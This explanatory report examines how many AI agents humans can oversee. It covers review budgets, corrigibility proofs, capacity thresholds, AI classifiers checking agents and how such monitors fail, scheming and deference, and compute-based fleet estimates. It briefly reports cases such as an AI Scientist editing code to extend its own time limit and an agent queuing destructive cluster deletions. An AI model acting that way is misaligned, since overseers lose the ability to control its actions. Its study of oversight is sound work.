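# The ratio of human overseers to running AI agents

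## Agents, actions and hours of human review

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, such as a command line, a web browser or an email account, and has some freedom in how it carries out a task. The ratio of human overseers to running agents compares how much these agents do with how much of it people have time to check. A company can start another agent by running the same model again, and the world's chips could run tens of millions of agents or more. Finding and training another competent reviewer takes longer, so the agents' work can grow much faster than people's capacity to check it.

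### What to count

People use the word "agent" loosely. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework written for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) reserve it for systems that repeatedly plan a step, act with the available tools and observe the result. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives the example of a user who asks Claude to file the receipts from a business trip. Claude transcribes each photo, picks out the vendor and the amount, chooses a category and submits the expense. If the system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap, Claude might stop and ask whether to look up the company's policy before trying again.

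This report counts each continuously running session of this kind as one agent, so a thousand sessions of one model are a thousand agents. An action is one step with an effect outside the model's own text, such as running a command, editing a file, sending a message or submitting the expense. Reasoning about the expense's category does not count as an action.

Anthropic used nearly the same unit in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of 998,481 tool calls, which are a model's requests for an outside program to do something. It analyzed single calls because it could not reliably tell which of its customers' requests belonged to the same session. Even the company that serves the model therefore cannot count the agents behind much of its traffic, though it can count their actions. Tool calls also differ greatly in how much they do. One call can run a script that sends ten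 thousand emails, while a long editing job may take hundreds of calls to change one file.

The ratio should count concurrent agents, meaning those running at the same moment. This number can differ a lot from the total over a project. Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, set 16 agents to work in parallel on a C compiler (a program that turns source code into machine instructions), and the job took nearly 2,000 sessions. Someone auditing the project afterwards would have had to read all of those sessions, while a live supervisor would have had 16 agents to follow.

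The number of registered users or accounts is a poor substitute for the number of running agents. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026), the heaviest 1% of users on its own staff were generating more than 60 hours of work a day from Codex, its coding agent, by June 2026. Each of them therefore had at least two and a half agents running behind one account, averaged over the whole day. Company registers can miss even more. *Most security teams don't know how many AI agents they're running* (Columbus, 2026) describes a large company that had approved 300 agents and found 18,000 active when it switched on a discovery tool. That figure comes from CrowdStrike, which sells the tool, and may be too high, but even a tenth of it would be six times the approved number.

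Another unit is the human-equivalent worker, the amount of AI output that matches one person's full-time work on tasks the AI can do. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (October 2025) estimated about 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. It started from an estimated 19 trillion tokens a day (a token is about three quarters of an English word). If a person thinks through 240,000 tokens in a working day, that is equivalent to 80 million workers. Epoch AI also divided by the tokens GPT-5 typically needed for a day's worth of human software tasks, 800,000 to 8 million, and got 2.4 to 24 million workers. Most of the spread between these results comes from how a day's work is defined, and none of them is a count of running sessions.

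The faster agents think, the wider the gap between the number of agents and the number of human workers they equal. In the scenario in AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a leading company runs about a million copies of its AI at 50 times human thinking speed by the end of 2027. The company would have about a million agents to oversee, equal to about 50 million human workers by thinking time alone.

A few companies have published figures closer to the ratio itself. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August 2026, up from less than one before June. That is about 25 agent-hours per human workday, or roughly one agent running around the clock for each person at work that day. *The Agent Workforce Kit* (Dominguez, 2026) reports six agent-hours per human hour, from Anthropic's study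 of its own workforce. Both figures measure running time, which indicates little about output. They also overstate human oversight, because most of the human hours went into research, engineering and meetings rather than checking agents.

### The examined share

A reviewer-hour is one hour of one person's attention spent checking what agents did or propose to do. The examined share is the fraction of all agent actions that a person looks at:

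examined share = (reviewer-hours × actions checked per hour) ÷ (agents × hours each runs × actions per agent-hour)

The formula assumes that no action is checked more than once. Suppose a company runs 200 agents for eight hours and each agent takes 100 actions an hour, for a total of 160,000 actions. If five reviewers each spend six hours checking one action a minute, together they check 1,800 actions, or about 1.1% of the total.

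| Change to the example | Actions taken | Actions checked | Examined share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 160,000 | 1,800 | 1.1% |
| Agents run all 24 hours | 480,000 | 1,800 | 0.4% |
| 2,000 agents | 1,600,000 | 1,800 | 0.1% |
| 50 reviewers | 160,000 | 18,000 | 11% |
| Each check takes five minutes | 160,000 | 360 | 0.2% |

To look at everything at one action a minute, the company would need about 445 reviewers for its 200 agents. Or turn the sum around: 30 reviewer-hours spread over 160,000 actions leaves about 0.7 seconds for each. *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* argues for thinking in these terms, as a budget of human time per action. In many cases, on that view, people could eventually understand any particular action if they investigated for long enough, and what they lack is the time to do so for every action. The budget then determines how subtle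 a fault they can find. This is why the speed of checking is a choice and not a constant. Reviewers who halve the time they give each action double the examined share, and they will probably miss more. (They also tire and err, so a checked action is not a safe one.)

The examined share is a much stricter measure than the share of actions with a "human in the loop". Anthropic estimated that 73% of the tool calls in its sample had a human in the loop, which could mean that a person approved the action or was only available to interrupt it.

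A low share of reviewed actions does not by itself show that oversight is inadequate, since most actions matter little. Anthropic classed only 0.8% of tool calls as irreversible. If that held for the 200 agents, they would take 1,280 irreversible actions a day, and five reviewers with 1,800 checks a day could review them all. Reid and colleagues recommend using automated rules for low-risk, reversible actions and people for the rest. But this depends on sorting the actions correctly. In Anthropic's study, Claude did the sorting, on one company's traffic, nearly half of which was software engineering. Many reversible actions also do damage if nobody reverses them.

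### Before, during and after

The formula treats all reviewer-hours as alike, but a person can spend them checking actions before they happen, watching the agent work, or auditing the record later.

An agent has to wait when reviewers check its actions beforehand. If the five reviewers had to approve every action, they would clear 300 an hour, so each of the 200 agents could take 1.5 actions an hour instead of 100. The examined share would rise to 100%, but the company would lose nearly all the work it wanted. The agents would do nothing during the two hours when the reviewers do something else.

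Milder versions of this already occur. Dominguez says the agent spends 80% of an interactive Claude session at Anthropic idle, waiting for a person to answer. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention*, describes the 80% as the share of session delays that come from waiting for human input, which is a smaller claim.

One remedy is to have people approve more work at a time. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a Plan Mode in which the user reviews, edits and approves the whole plan before the agent acts. Anthropic introduced it partly because users sometimes stop paying attention to repeated permission requests. Plan Mode saves many hours of review, but the user checks only what the agent plans to do, not what it does. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point to experienced developers who treat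 a plan as a reliable guide to what the agent will do.

When people oversee an agent by watching it work, they let it run and step in when needed. Claude Code users move towards this approach as they gain experience. Anthropic found that newer users turned off manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns to around 9% (a turn is one stretch of work before Claude stops). Anthropic interprets this as a sign of active monitoring, which seems fair for someone watching one or two agents. In the 200-agent company, however, each reviewer would have to watch 40 agents, which together would take an action every 0.9 seconds. The reviewer would also have to be watching at the right moment, since checking at four o'clock can't stop an agent from deleting a file at two.

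Auditing afterwards is the easiest kind of review to schedule, because nobody has to wait for it and a reviewer can take a sample the next morning. Reid and colleagues suggest having reviewers reconstruct completed workflows, including the points where someone could have intervened. The drawback is that the agent has already acted, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that rolling back its work may be impossible when its actions were irreversible. The same objection applies to an agent that asks permission after taking an irreversible action, which *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) calls "notification rather than control". An audit can still improve the next run, for instance by leading someone to withdraw a permission.

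*Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* distinguishes between too few checks (low throughput) and checks that come too late (high latency). The examined share measures only throughput, so a thousand approvals in advance count the same as a thousand audits a week later.

### Accepting correction and getting it

Much of the research on keeping AI under control concerns how the agent should behave toward its overseers. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call a system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction. It must at least tolerate their attempts to alter it or turn it off, and must not deceive them. It should repair broken safety measures, or at least report them, and any new agents it creates must be corrigible too. They contrast this with the software of their day, which people could simply stop and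 modify "when a bug is discovered", though that depends on a person discovering the bug.

In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) prove that the expected result for the human is not negative if an agent is obedient and cautious and ensures that its overseer is vigilant. An obedient agent shuts down when a person tells it to. An agent is cautious if stopping it does no harm in expectation. A vigilant overseer asks for shutdown whenever, on the information available, letting the agent continue has a worse expected result than stopping it. Carey and Everitt describe the combination as "a joint property of the agent and human" and concede that its need for constant supervision may make it impractical.

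Vigilance is defined "on the information available", so an overseer who has seen nothing of a particular agent, but has reason to believe that such agents help on average, counts as vigilant even while that agent does damage. The theorem's guarantee applies only to the average. Identifying a harmful exception requires more information, and gathering it takes reviewer-hours.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proves that corrigibility and benefit to people are logically independent. Half of the proof pairs an agent that always defers to its overseer with an overseer who always answers "ON", so the agent is never told to stop, although it would obey. Nayebi also shows that his own design benefits people, but that result assumes a vigilant overseer.

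Even if all 200 agents in the example are perfectly corrigible, one of them could misread its instructions and take a single harmful action. Reviewers who pick their 1,800 checks at random would have a 1.1% chance of looking at that action. The agents would have to take about 60 harmful actions that day for the reviewers to have an even chance of seeing one, and the reviewers might still not recognise it as harmful. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) cites a similar argument by Arnold and Scheutz that, unless someone detects misbehaviour early, it may cause serious harm before anyone uses the tools for correcting it.

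A corrigible agent can alert its overseers to some problems itself. Soares and colleagues require such an agent to report broken safety measures, and Anthropic found that on complex tasks Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. This helps when the agent is unsure, but an agent that confidently misunderstands its task won't report the mistake. Each question also uses some of the hours available for human review.

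Reviewers must also be able to act on what they notice. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that real control requires evidence good enough to judge by, enough time to judge it, permission to step in and a way to change the outcome. Reid and colleagues describe the last two as the power to stop an agent, pause a workflow, take away an agent's tools or roll back staged actions. These requirements apply to all the agents that are running. In the company that had approved 300 agents and found 18,000, every agent might have obeyed an order to stop, but nobody knew that most of them existed until the discovery.

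## Four views on what to do when agents outnumber reviewers

When agents produce more work than people can check, an organisation can run fewer agents, have people check a chosen part of the work, let AI do the checking, or design the work so that less of it needs checking. Each option has defenders, most of whom would combine it with others, but they disagree about which to rely on most as the number of agents grows.

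### Run only as many agents as people can review

Reid and colleagues describe a practical form of this view, which they call reviewer capacity thresholds. An organisation decides how much review one person can sustain in a given period, with a separate limit for each level of risk. It then tracks how long requests wait, how long reviewers spend on each, how often they override the agent and how many planted errors they catch. If the load exceeds the limit, the organisation must slow the agents, pause the less important ones or add reviewers.

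In the company with 200 agents, the five reviewers have time to check every irreversible action if they check nothing else. With 400 agents, there would be about 2,560 irreversible actions a day, but the reviewers could check only 1,800. The company would have to hire three more reviewers, pause about 120 agents, or make the agents wait for approval, which would cut their irreversible actions by about 30%.

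Without a threshold, reviewers absorb the extra load by looking less closely. The company's records won't show this, because every action still has an approval beside it. Reid and colleagues warn that this can go on long before any particular failure gets through. To detect the decline, they suggest slipping known errors into the actions under review. They would also compare what reviewers catch in past cases at their normal workload with what a review with enough time and resources finds.

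One reason to set the limit low, according to Mitchell and colleagues, is that overseeing agents makes people worse at it. They build on the "irony of automation" that Bainbridge described in 1983, in which operators get less practice as a system does more by itself, and so are less ready when it fails. Someone who approves an agent's code all day writes less code and may slowly lose the ability to spot errors. Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop in which tired reviewers tend to approve plans that read smoothly, and if developers train models on those approvals, the models get better at producing plans that discourage scrutiny.

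They ask for breaks, rotation between tasks, regular work without AI, and reviewers who gain nothing from approving, but they do not propose a cap on the number of agents. Several of the measures they ask for take hours away from review, so an organisation that adopts them and wants to check as much as before must hire more people or run fewer agents.

They consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions in the middle of a running plan. That seems right about the difficulty of the job. The evidence for a lasting loss of skill is weaker, since part of it comes from self-reports and a brain-activity study of people writing essays with a language model. A limit on shift length is easier to defend than a claim that reviewing wears people out over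 years.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, monitor it, interpret its output, override it and stop it. A system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, under certain EU safety laws, or if its intended use falls within one of eight areas, such as education or the administration of justice. An ordinary coding agent would usually fall outside both groups. Article 14 does not yet apply, because EU legislators have postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

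Article 14 does not set a ratio of overseers to agents or a minimum share of the agents' work that people must examine. It specifies a number of people only for remote biometric identification, where two people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. *Regulating AI Agents*, by Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, also finds a gap between the duties of providers and those of deployers, the organisations that put a system to use. Providers must build in oversight measures or specify them. Deployers must put competent people with training and authority in charge, but the Act does not clearly oblige them to carry out the providers' measures. On that reading, one trained person with a stop button might satisfy the law for ten agents or for ten thousand, although a regulator could object that nobody can "effectively" oversee ten thousand.

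Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the main objection to this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that requiring people to approve every action removes most of the benefit of automation, so either reviewers end up approving actions without properly checking them or a less safe competitor wins.

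Capacity thresholds deal fairly well with rubber-stamping, because planted errors expose it and separate risk levels spare reviewers the trivial cases. Competition is a harder problem, since a company that pauses its agents cannot make its rivals do the same. The best reply is elsewhere in the same essay, where Narayanan and Kapoor point to steamboats, meatpacking and aviation, industries where companies cut corners on safety until regulation made them bear the cost. They add that the more cautious self-driving car companies have done better commercially. But a car crash is hard to hide, whereas an unexamined agent can make mistakes for months before anyone notices, so careless oversight may take much longer to hurt a company's business.

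### Have people examine a chosen few actions

A company that will not reduce its number of agents to match its reviewers can still choose which actions the reviewers check. This view draws on the idea of a budget of human time per action, from *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, by Buck Shlegeris, who leads the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. He distinguishes actions that people lack the time to understand from actions that are too subtle for anyone to understand. Other researchers often treat the subtle actions as the main problem.

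He accepts that this distinction has a limit. If an action is subtle enough that investigating it would cost more than an AI project's entire budget, it makes no difference whether people can't afford to understand it or simply can't. But he expects much of the risk to come from early powerful models that are not much smarter than people. If such a model took a dangerous action, a whole project investigating it would probably find the danger, while a reviewer with a few minutes might well miss it.

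The budget is an average, and reviewers can spend it unevenly. The five reviewers in the example have 30 hours a day between them, which they could divide in any of these ways:

| What the reviewers examine | Number of actions | Time for each |
|---|---|---|
| Every action | 160,000 | 0.7 seconds |
| Every irreversible action | 1,280 | 1.4 minutes |
| The 60 that look most important | 60 | 30 minutes |
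| One investigation per reviewer | 5 | 6 hours |

The longer checks can catch errors that don't show in an agent's output. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, describes an agent in a computational biology laboratory that had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. Its answers fell within the accepted range, so anyone who checked only the output would have passed them. When the scientists reconstructed the agent's steps, they found that it had used a single fly, whose speed happened to be close to the average, to represent the whole group.

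Reconstruction takes a lot of work, though. Passi and Singh cite another case in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words to answer one trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents.

If reviewers choose actions only by how important they look, they miss the harmful ones that look harmless. A random sample can include those too. If reviewers check 1,800 random actions and find nothing wrong, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 in 600 are harmful, assuming they recognise harm when they see it. The same sample would support the same conclusion about 160 million actions, so sampling is attractive when agents multiply faster than reviewers. But a rate of 1 in 600 would still mean about 266 harmful actions among the day's 160,000.

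Shlegeris is thinking mostly of training, in which overseers' judgments teach the model how to behave. If more capable models learn more from each judgment, developers might do better to collect far fewer judgments and take much more care over each. Training is well suited to examining only a small share of outputs, because each judgment can affect every later session of the model, while a check on a running agent may affect only one action.

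Late judgments also make some kinds of training less effective. Extra reviewers raise throughput but may do little to reduce latency. A six-hour investigation that one person must do takes six hours however many colleagues are free. Anyone who wants to examine a few actions deeply must therefore delay those actions or accept that some of the damage will be discovered only afterwards.

Emre Kazim, co-founder of the AI governance company Holistic AI, writes in SiliconANGLE's *Human-in-the-loop has hit the wall. It's time for AI to oversee AI* (2026) that no serious technology leader regards a sampled audit as real oversight of systems that change thousands of times a second. Kazim has a commercial interest in the alternative, but he has a point where a single action can do great damage. Sampling works much better when harm accumulates from many small errors. If an agent misfiles 2% of expenses,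 reviewers who check 1,800 of them will find about 36 errors.

### Let AI examine AI

Anthropic has argued for this view in defending its own product. It announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that an AI classifier, rather than the user, would check each tool call in new sessions on several of its plans. The classifier tries to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After a block, Claude usually looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approvals.

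The argument starts from the fact that people approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic concedes that most commands are probably safe, so this figure alone proves little. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they do push back when a decision seems worth their attention. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two ways users could avoid constant permission prompts. They could run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that is safe but needs new configuration for each added ability, or they could skip permissions, which is unsafe in most situations. It is therefore fair to compare the automated reviewer, a classifier, with people who click through prompts or have turned them off. In a test with 1,053 paid testers, the classifier blocked 89% of dangerous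 commands, while the testers blocked 13.6%.

Anthropic also gives internal examples, including a long session in which Claude tried to stop processes across roughly 2,000 parts of a computing cluster and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of chips. The classifier flagged the commands before they ran, whereas a person auditing a sample the next morning would have been too late to stop them.

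An automated reviewer can also read material that people have no time for. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) argues for monitoring the reasoning a model writes before it answers, which can be far more effective at finding misbehaviour than monitoring actions and outputs alone. But when OpenAI released its tests for this kind of monitoring, it said the field was still exploring how reliable the method would be in the future.

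The main objection is that an AI reviewer may share the agent's faults. Reid and colleagues warn that an AI judge can make the same errors as the system it evaluates, or be too agreeable towards it. If developers train the agent on the judge's scores, the agent may also learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Human reviewers can share blind spots too, but two sessions of the same model may have nearly all the same ones, so a second check by that model could add much less protection than an independent check would.

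Kazim proposes keeping the AI that checks separate from the AI that acts, and having people set the rules and thresholds. This helps prevent agents from approving their own work, but separate systems can still make the same mistakes. To address the training problem, Reid and colleagues recommend keeping the monitors' scores out of any signal used to train the agents. Organisations could also plant errors to test automated reviewers, as they can with human ones.

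A classifier like Anthropic's is also limited because it looks for dangerous actions, and the fruit fly analysis contained none. The classifier would probably have let the agent finish and report a result that was right by luck. Even for dangerous actions, Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. That advice deserves some weight because it runs against the company's commercial interest. Anthropic sells the agent and reports that business customers who adopted auto mode complete about 25% more code changes.

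How much work this approach saves human reviewers depends partly on the automated reviewer's false alarm rate. If it sent 1% of harmless actions to people, the 200 agents would generate about 1,600 needless checks a day, nearly as many as the five reviewers can handle. Auto mode avoids many of these checks by sending most blocked actions back to Claude, but people then see less of what the agent tried to do.

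### Reduce the need to examine

When agents outnumber reviewers, an organisation can improve its checking, limit the damage that an unchecked action could do, or use agents whose behaviour it has good reason to trust.

Narayanan and Kapoor favour limits on agents, most of them borrowed from older branches of engineering. Under the principle of least privilege, an agent gets access only to what its task requires. A circuit breaker stops it automatically when some measure crosses a safety threshold. Designers can also make actions reversible so that people can undo mistakes. If half of the example company's 1,280 irreversible actions were file deletions, keeping deleted files recoverable for a month would cut the number needing prior approval to 640.

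Passi and Singh use "steering" to mean the work that people do before an agent starts, and divide it into configuration and guidance. Configuration sets boundaries, such as which folders the agent can open, how many tool calls it can make and which actions need approval. Guidance shapes how the agent works within those boundaries, for instance when a person revises the plan with the agent or breaks a large task into smaller ones. Steering appeals to short-staffed organisations because one careful setup covers a whole run, or many runs, while review takes time for every action.

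However, steering requires users to foresee what might go wrong. The biologists in the fieldwork argued over how much of the scientific method to put in the agent's instructions. Brief instructions left the agent room to misread the task, while very detailed ones meant the scientists had already done much of the thinking, so the agent's success was weaker evidence of its ability. Passi and Singh conclude that steering alone does not guarantee effective oversight, and they consider real-time monitoring and later auditing necessary as well.

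In one of their examples, the AI Scientist, a system from Sakana AI, was supposed to stop and report when an experiment ran too long. In testing, it tried to edit the code to extend its own time limit. A limit that the agent can rewrite offers little protection, and someone has to check what the agent did to discover the attempt. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt raise the related problem that an emergency shut-off works only if someone has anticipated the events that should trigger it. Crude caps are less vulnerable to this problem. A limit of 50 emails an hour restricts the damage from a mass mailing whatever its cause, though it also obstructs the agent when a customer needs it to send 500.

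Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, published in February 2026, takes up the case for trust. According to the post, it will become less and less competitive or feasible to avoid leaving decisions to AIs as they improve. Under full deference, AIs would do almost all the work of building their successors, managing risks and choosing strategy, and people would no longer have a reliable way to prevent disaster if those AIs turned out to be badly misaligned. The post therefore requires that the AIs not be scheming (secretly working against the people they serve), that they remain corrigible to some group of people, and that they do good work on tasks whose results nobody can check well.

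The AIs would not have to be perfect at the start. If they were good enough, they would use their position to make themselves and their successors more trustworthy, and the situation would stay stable. The author is fairly confident that something like this is possible but unsure how hard it would be to achieve. The author estimates that AIs with a good start and a modest lead over outside dangers would have perhaps a more than 90% chance of managing the risks, but warns that deferring in a rush poses huge risks and that buying more time would be much better.

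Trust scales to large numbers of agents more easily than review does, because it applies to the model. A developer can test one model and run a million sessions of it, whereas the work of review grows with every session. But a flaw that the tests miss will be present in all of them.

One objection is that nobody may be able to tell whether a model deserves the trust. The post mostly assumes that separate work has ruled out scheming, and it sets aside the possibility that a model behaves differently because it knows it is being tested. A sceptic would dispute both assumptions. Redwood Research's partial reply is that people should defer only to AIs slightly above the minimum ability needed for the job, since less capable ones are less likely to scheme and easier to oversee. People could also defer on some tasks while keeping control of others, which the author expects to matter well before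 full deference.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that alignment can keep AI systems safe and would rather prevent those systems from gaining dangerous amounts of power. Their confidence in limits depends on the premise that AI will not become meaningfully more capable than people working with AI. If it does, agents may find ways around limits that their designers thought secure. Alignment and limits on power could fail for different reasons, which is a good argument for using both.

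### Which views fit together

Some users mix these approaches. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* quotes Kai, an engineer who usually runs three or four sessions at once under automated review and checks on them when necessary. When Claude reviews a colleague's proposed code change on his behalf, he switches back to interactive mode and checks each review himself.

A larger organisation could go further by narrowing permissions to reduce the number of dangerous actions and using an automated reviewer to screen the rest. People would handle the actions it flagged and examine a random sample of those it let through, since otherwise they would have little idea what it was missing. If the backlog of flagged actions passed a capacity threshold, the organisation would pause some agents.

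Two of the stricter positions do not fit into such a mixture. A rule that people must approve every action leaves an automated reviewer with nothing to decide. Full deference gives up the ability to stop the agents, which the other approaches are meant to preserve. Between these extremes, the right mixture depends on several questions of fact:

- How many agents can run at once? If the number stays in the thousands, an organisation might hire enough reviewers to keep up. In the hundreds of millions, that becomes very hard to imagine.
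- How much can one person check, and for how long before attention slips? The more people can check, the fewer agents a capacity threshold would have to pause.
- Is a small examined share enough? It may be if most harm comes from frequent small errors that a sample would reveal, and probably not if it comes from rare disasters.
- What happens as agents take on longer tasks? They may need less attention per hour of work, so that one person can supervise more of them, or they may leave records so long that nobody can follow even one.
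- How good are automated reviewers, and do they miss the same things as the agents they check? If their errors are few and mostly independent, people can safely leave much of the checking to them. If not, the case for running fewer agents or restricting them more tightly becomes much stronger.

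## How many agents the available chips could run

Most published estimates of how many agents could run at once come from a single division:

agents = available compute ÷ compute per agent

Published estimates of how many agents the available chips could run differ by a factor of thousands, mainly because forecasters count different chips and expect agents to work at different speeds. Some forecasters also count human-equivalent workers instead of running sessions. Researchers usually measure compute in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are the additions and multiplications that chips perform. The newest estimates also include memory, because chips often run out of it before they run out of processing capacity.

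### Copies on the training chips

Early forecasters started with the chips used to train the model, because those become available when training ends. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each.

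If training takes 10³⁰ FLOP and each copy needs 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, a copy uses about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP in a year, so the training compute equals about 300 million copy-years. The number of copies that can run at once depends on how quickly the chips can supply that compute. If training took four months, the same chips could run about 900 million copies at once.

In 2023 the AI forecaster Tom Davidson made a similar estimate for GPT-4, a model that already existed, and arrived at about 300,000 copies. The sum goes like this:

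- Training took about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP over 115 days, so the chips delivered about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second.
- GPT-4 needed about 10¹² FLOP to produce a token, so a copy writing 10 tokens a second needed 10¹³ FLOP per second.
- 3 × 10¹⁸ ÷ 10¹³ = 300,000.

A copy that writes twice as fast needs twice the compute, so the chips can run half as many copies. The number also depends on the model. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that GPT-5 needed 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token. At that rate, GPT-4's training chips could run 500,000 to 3 million copies of GPT-5 at the same speed. But chips usually do less arithmetic per second when serving a model than when training one. Epoch AI assumed that they reach only 5% to 30% of their maximum when serving, which reduces the number of copies they can run.

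A company with useful agents could also rent more chips, although its rivals would bid for the same ones. Later estimates therefore start from all the chips that a company or the world has.

### Fewer copies at higher speed

AI 2027, published in April 2025, forecast that a leading company would run about a million copies of an AI at 50 times human thinking speed using only 6% of its compute, mostly on chips specialised for running models. Each copy would think at 500 words, or about 670 tokens, per second.

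That is far faster than companies normally serve their models. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives speeds of roughly 30 to 60 tokens a second for several leading models in May 2026. At 50 tokens a second, it would take about 13 million agents to match the total output of AI 2027's million copies. If agents take a fixed number of actions per thousand tokens, both fleets take the same number of actions per hour and have the same examined share. Someone watching the fast fleet live would have fewer sessions to follow, but much less time to react to each.

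AI 2027's assumptions about chip supply have so far held up better than its assumption about speed. It forecast that the world's AI chips would reach the equivalent of 100 million H100s by December 2027 (the H100 is a 2022 Nvidia chip that analysts use as a yardstick). The Decoder reported in January 2026 that the total had passed 15 million. Reaching 100 million in the following two years would require growth of about 2.6-fold a year. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports growth of about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown more slowly since 2024, at about 2.5-fold a year. If either trend continues, the forecast of 100 million will be about right or a little low.

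AI 2027 also expected a leading company to hold 15% to 20% of the total, or at least 15 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) estimates from the power capacity of OpenAI's data centres that the company had about 1.7 million. To reach 15 million in two years, OpenAI would have to triple its compute each year. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI's spending on compute is tripling each year and Anthropic's is quadrupling.

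The 6% is a choice about how to use the chips, and the number of copies rises in proportion to it. A company that devoted 30% of its compute to such copies would have five million.

### Workers and sessions

Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate of 7 million human-equivalent workers started from 19 trillion tokens a day at OpenAI, a figure it reached in two ways:

- **From the chips.** OpenAI had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents and used around 44% of them, or 480,000, to run models. After an allowance for imperfect use, these could perform about 10²⁵ FLOP a day, enough for 10 to 100 trillion tokens.
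- **From the traffic.** ChatGPT sent about 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens each, with a quarter as much again for outside programs that use the models, that makes 20 trillion tokens.

The agreement is mildly reassuring, although the message length is an assumption. Google reported processing roughly 35 trillion tokens a day around the same time, so the figure is at least plausible.

Estimating how many human workers a given number of tokens equals is much harder. Epoch AI equated one human workday with 240,000 tokens, based on a thinking speed of 380 words a minute, or with 0.8 to 8 million tokens, based on software tasks. An agent that writes 50 tokens a second for 24 hours produces about 4.3 million tokens. That equals 18 people based on thinking speed, or between half a person and five people based on software tasks.

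Epoch AI also tried an older method, dividing OpenAI's compute by an estimate of the human brain's, 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. This gives only about 100,000 workers. There is little reason to prefer this method, because nobody knows the brain's compute with any precision, and a model does not need the same amount of compute to match a brain's output.

The rate of token production makes estimates of copies and estimates of workers comparable. Dividing it by 50 tokens a second gives a number of agents in each case:

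| Estimate | Chips | Published result | Tokens per second | Agents at 50 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2023 | GPT-4's training chips | 300,000 copies | 3 million | 60,000 |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | OpenAI's chips for running models | 7 million workers | 220 million | 4.4 million |
| AI 2027, for the end of 2027 | 6% of a leading company's | 1 million fast copies | 670 million | 13 million |

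AI 2027's one million turns out to be a larger fleet than Epoch AI's seven million. (The 4.4 million is also a ceiling for 2025, since much of OpenAI's traffic came from people chatting and not from agents.)

01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), a post on a personal blog, estimates that the whole world's compute could support 6.8 million "digital employees". Epoch AI's figure is almost the same, at 7 million, but is not for the whole world's compute. After adjusting for speed, the post estimates that its digital employees could match 68 to 680 million people in writing code and documents. In operating ordinary desktop software, with its menus and loading times, they would be no faster than people and often slower, because agents took 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps. A single conversion from agents to workers would therefore be wrong for many kinds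 of work.

### How many agents fit on a chip

The number of agents a chip can run depends on memory speed as well as FLOP, because the chip must read the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) from memory to write each token. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* uses Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, as an example. Its weights take up about 500 gigabytes, which a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips can read in about 0.9 milliseconds.

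Fetching the model's weights for just one session would waste most of the rack's computing power. If 100 sessions are running, the rack reads the weights once and writes a token for each session. This sharing makes large numbers of agents affordable.

However, each session needs its own key-value cache, which stores intermediate results about the text the session has read so far. The chips read this cache again for every new token. It takes up about 280 megabytes for a session that has read 8,000 tokens and about 4.5 gigabytes for one that has read 128,000. The arithmetic per token also increases with the length of the text. In Epoch AI's basic model, a rack gains from extra sessions up to about 870 if each has read 8,000 tokens, but only up to about 130 if each has read 25,000.

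Epoch AI adjusted this model to fit 111 real test runs, then applied it to the 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025, roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power. The last two columns below convert its results into agents that each write 50 tokens a second:

| Tokens read per 1,000 written | Tokens written per second | Agents | Agents per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
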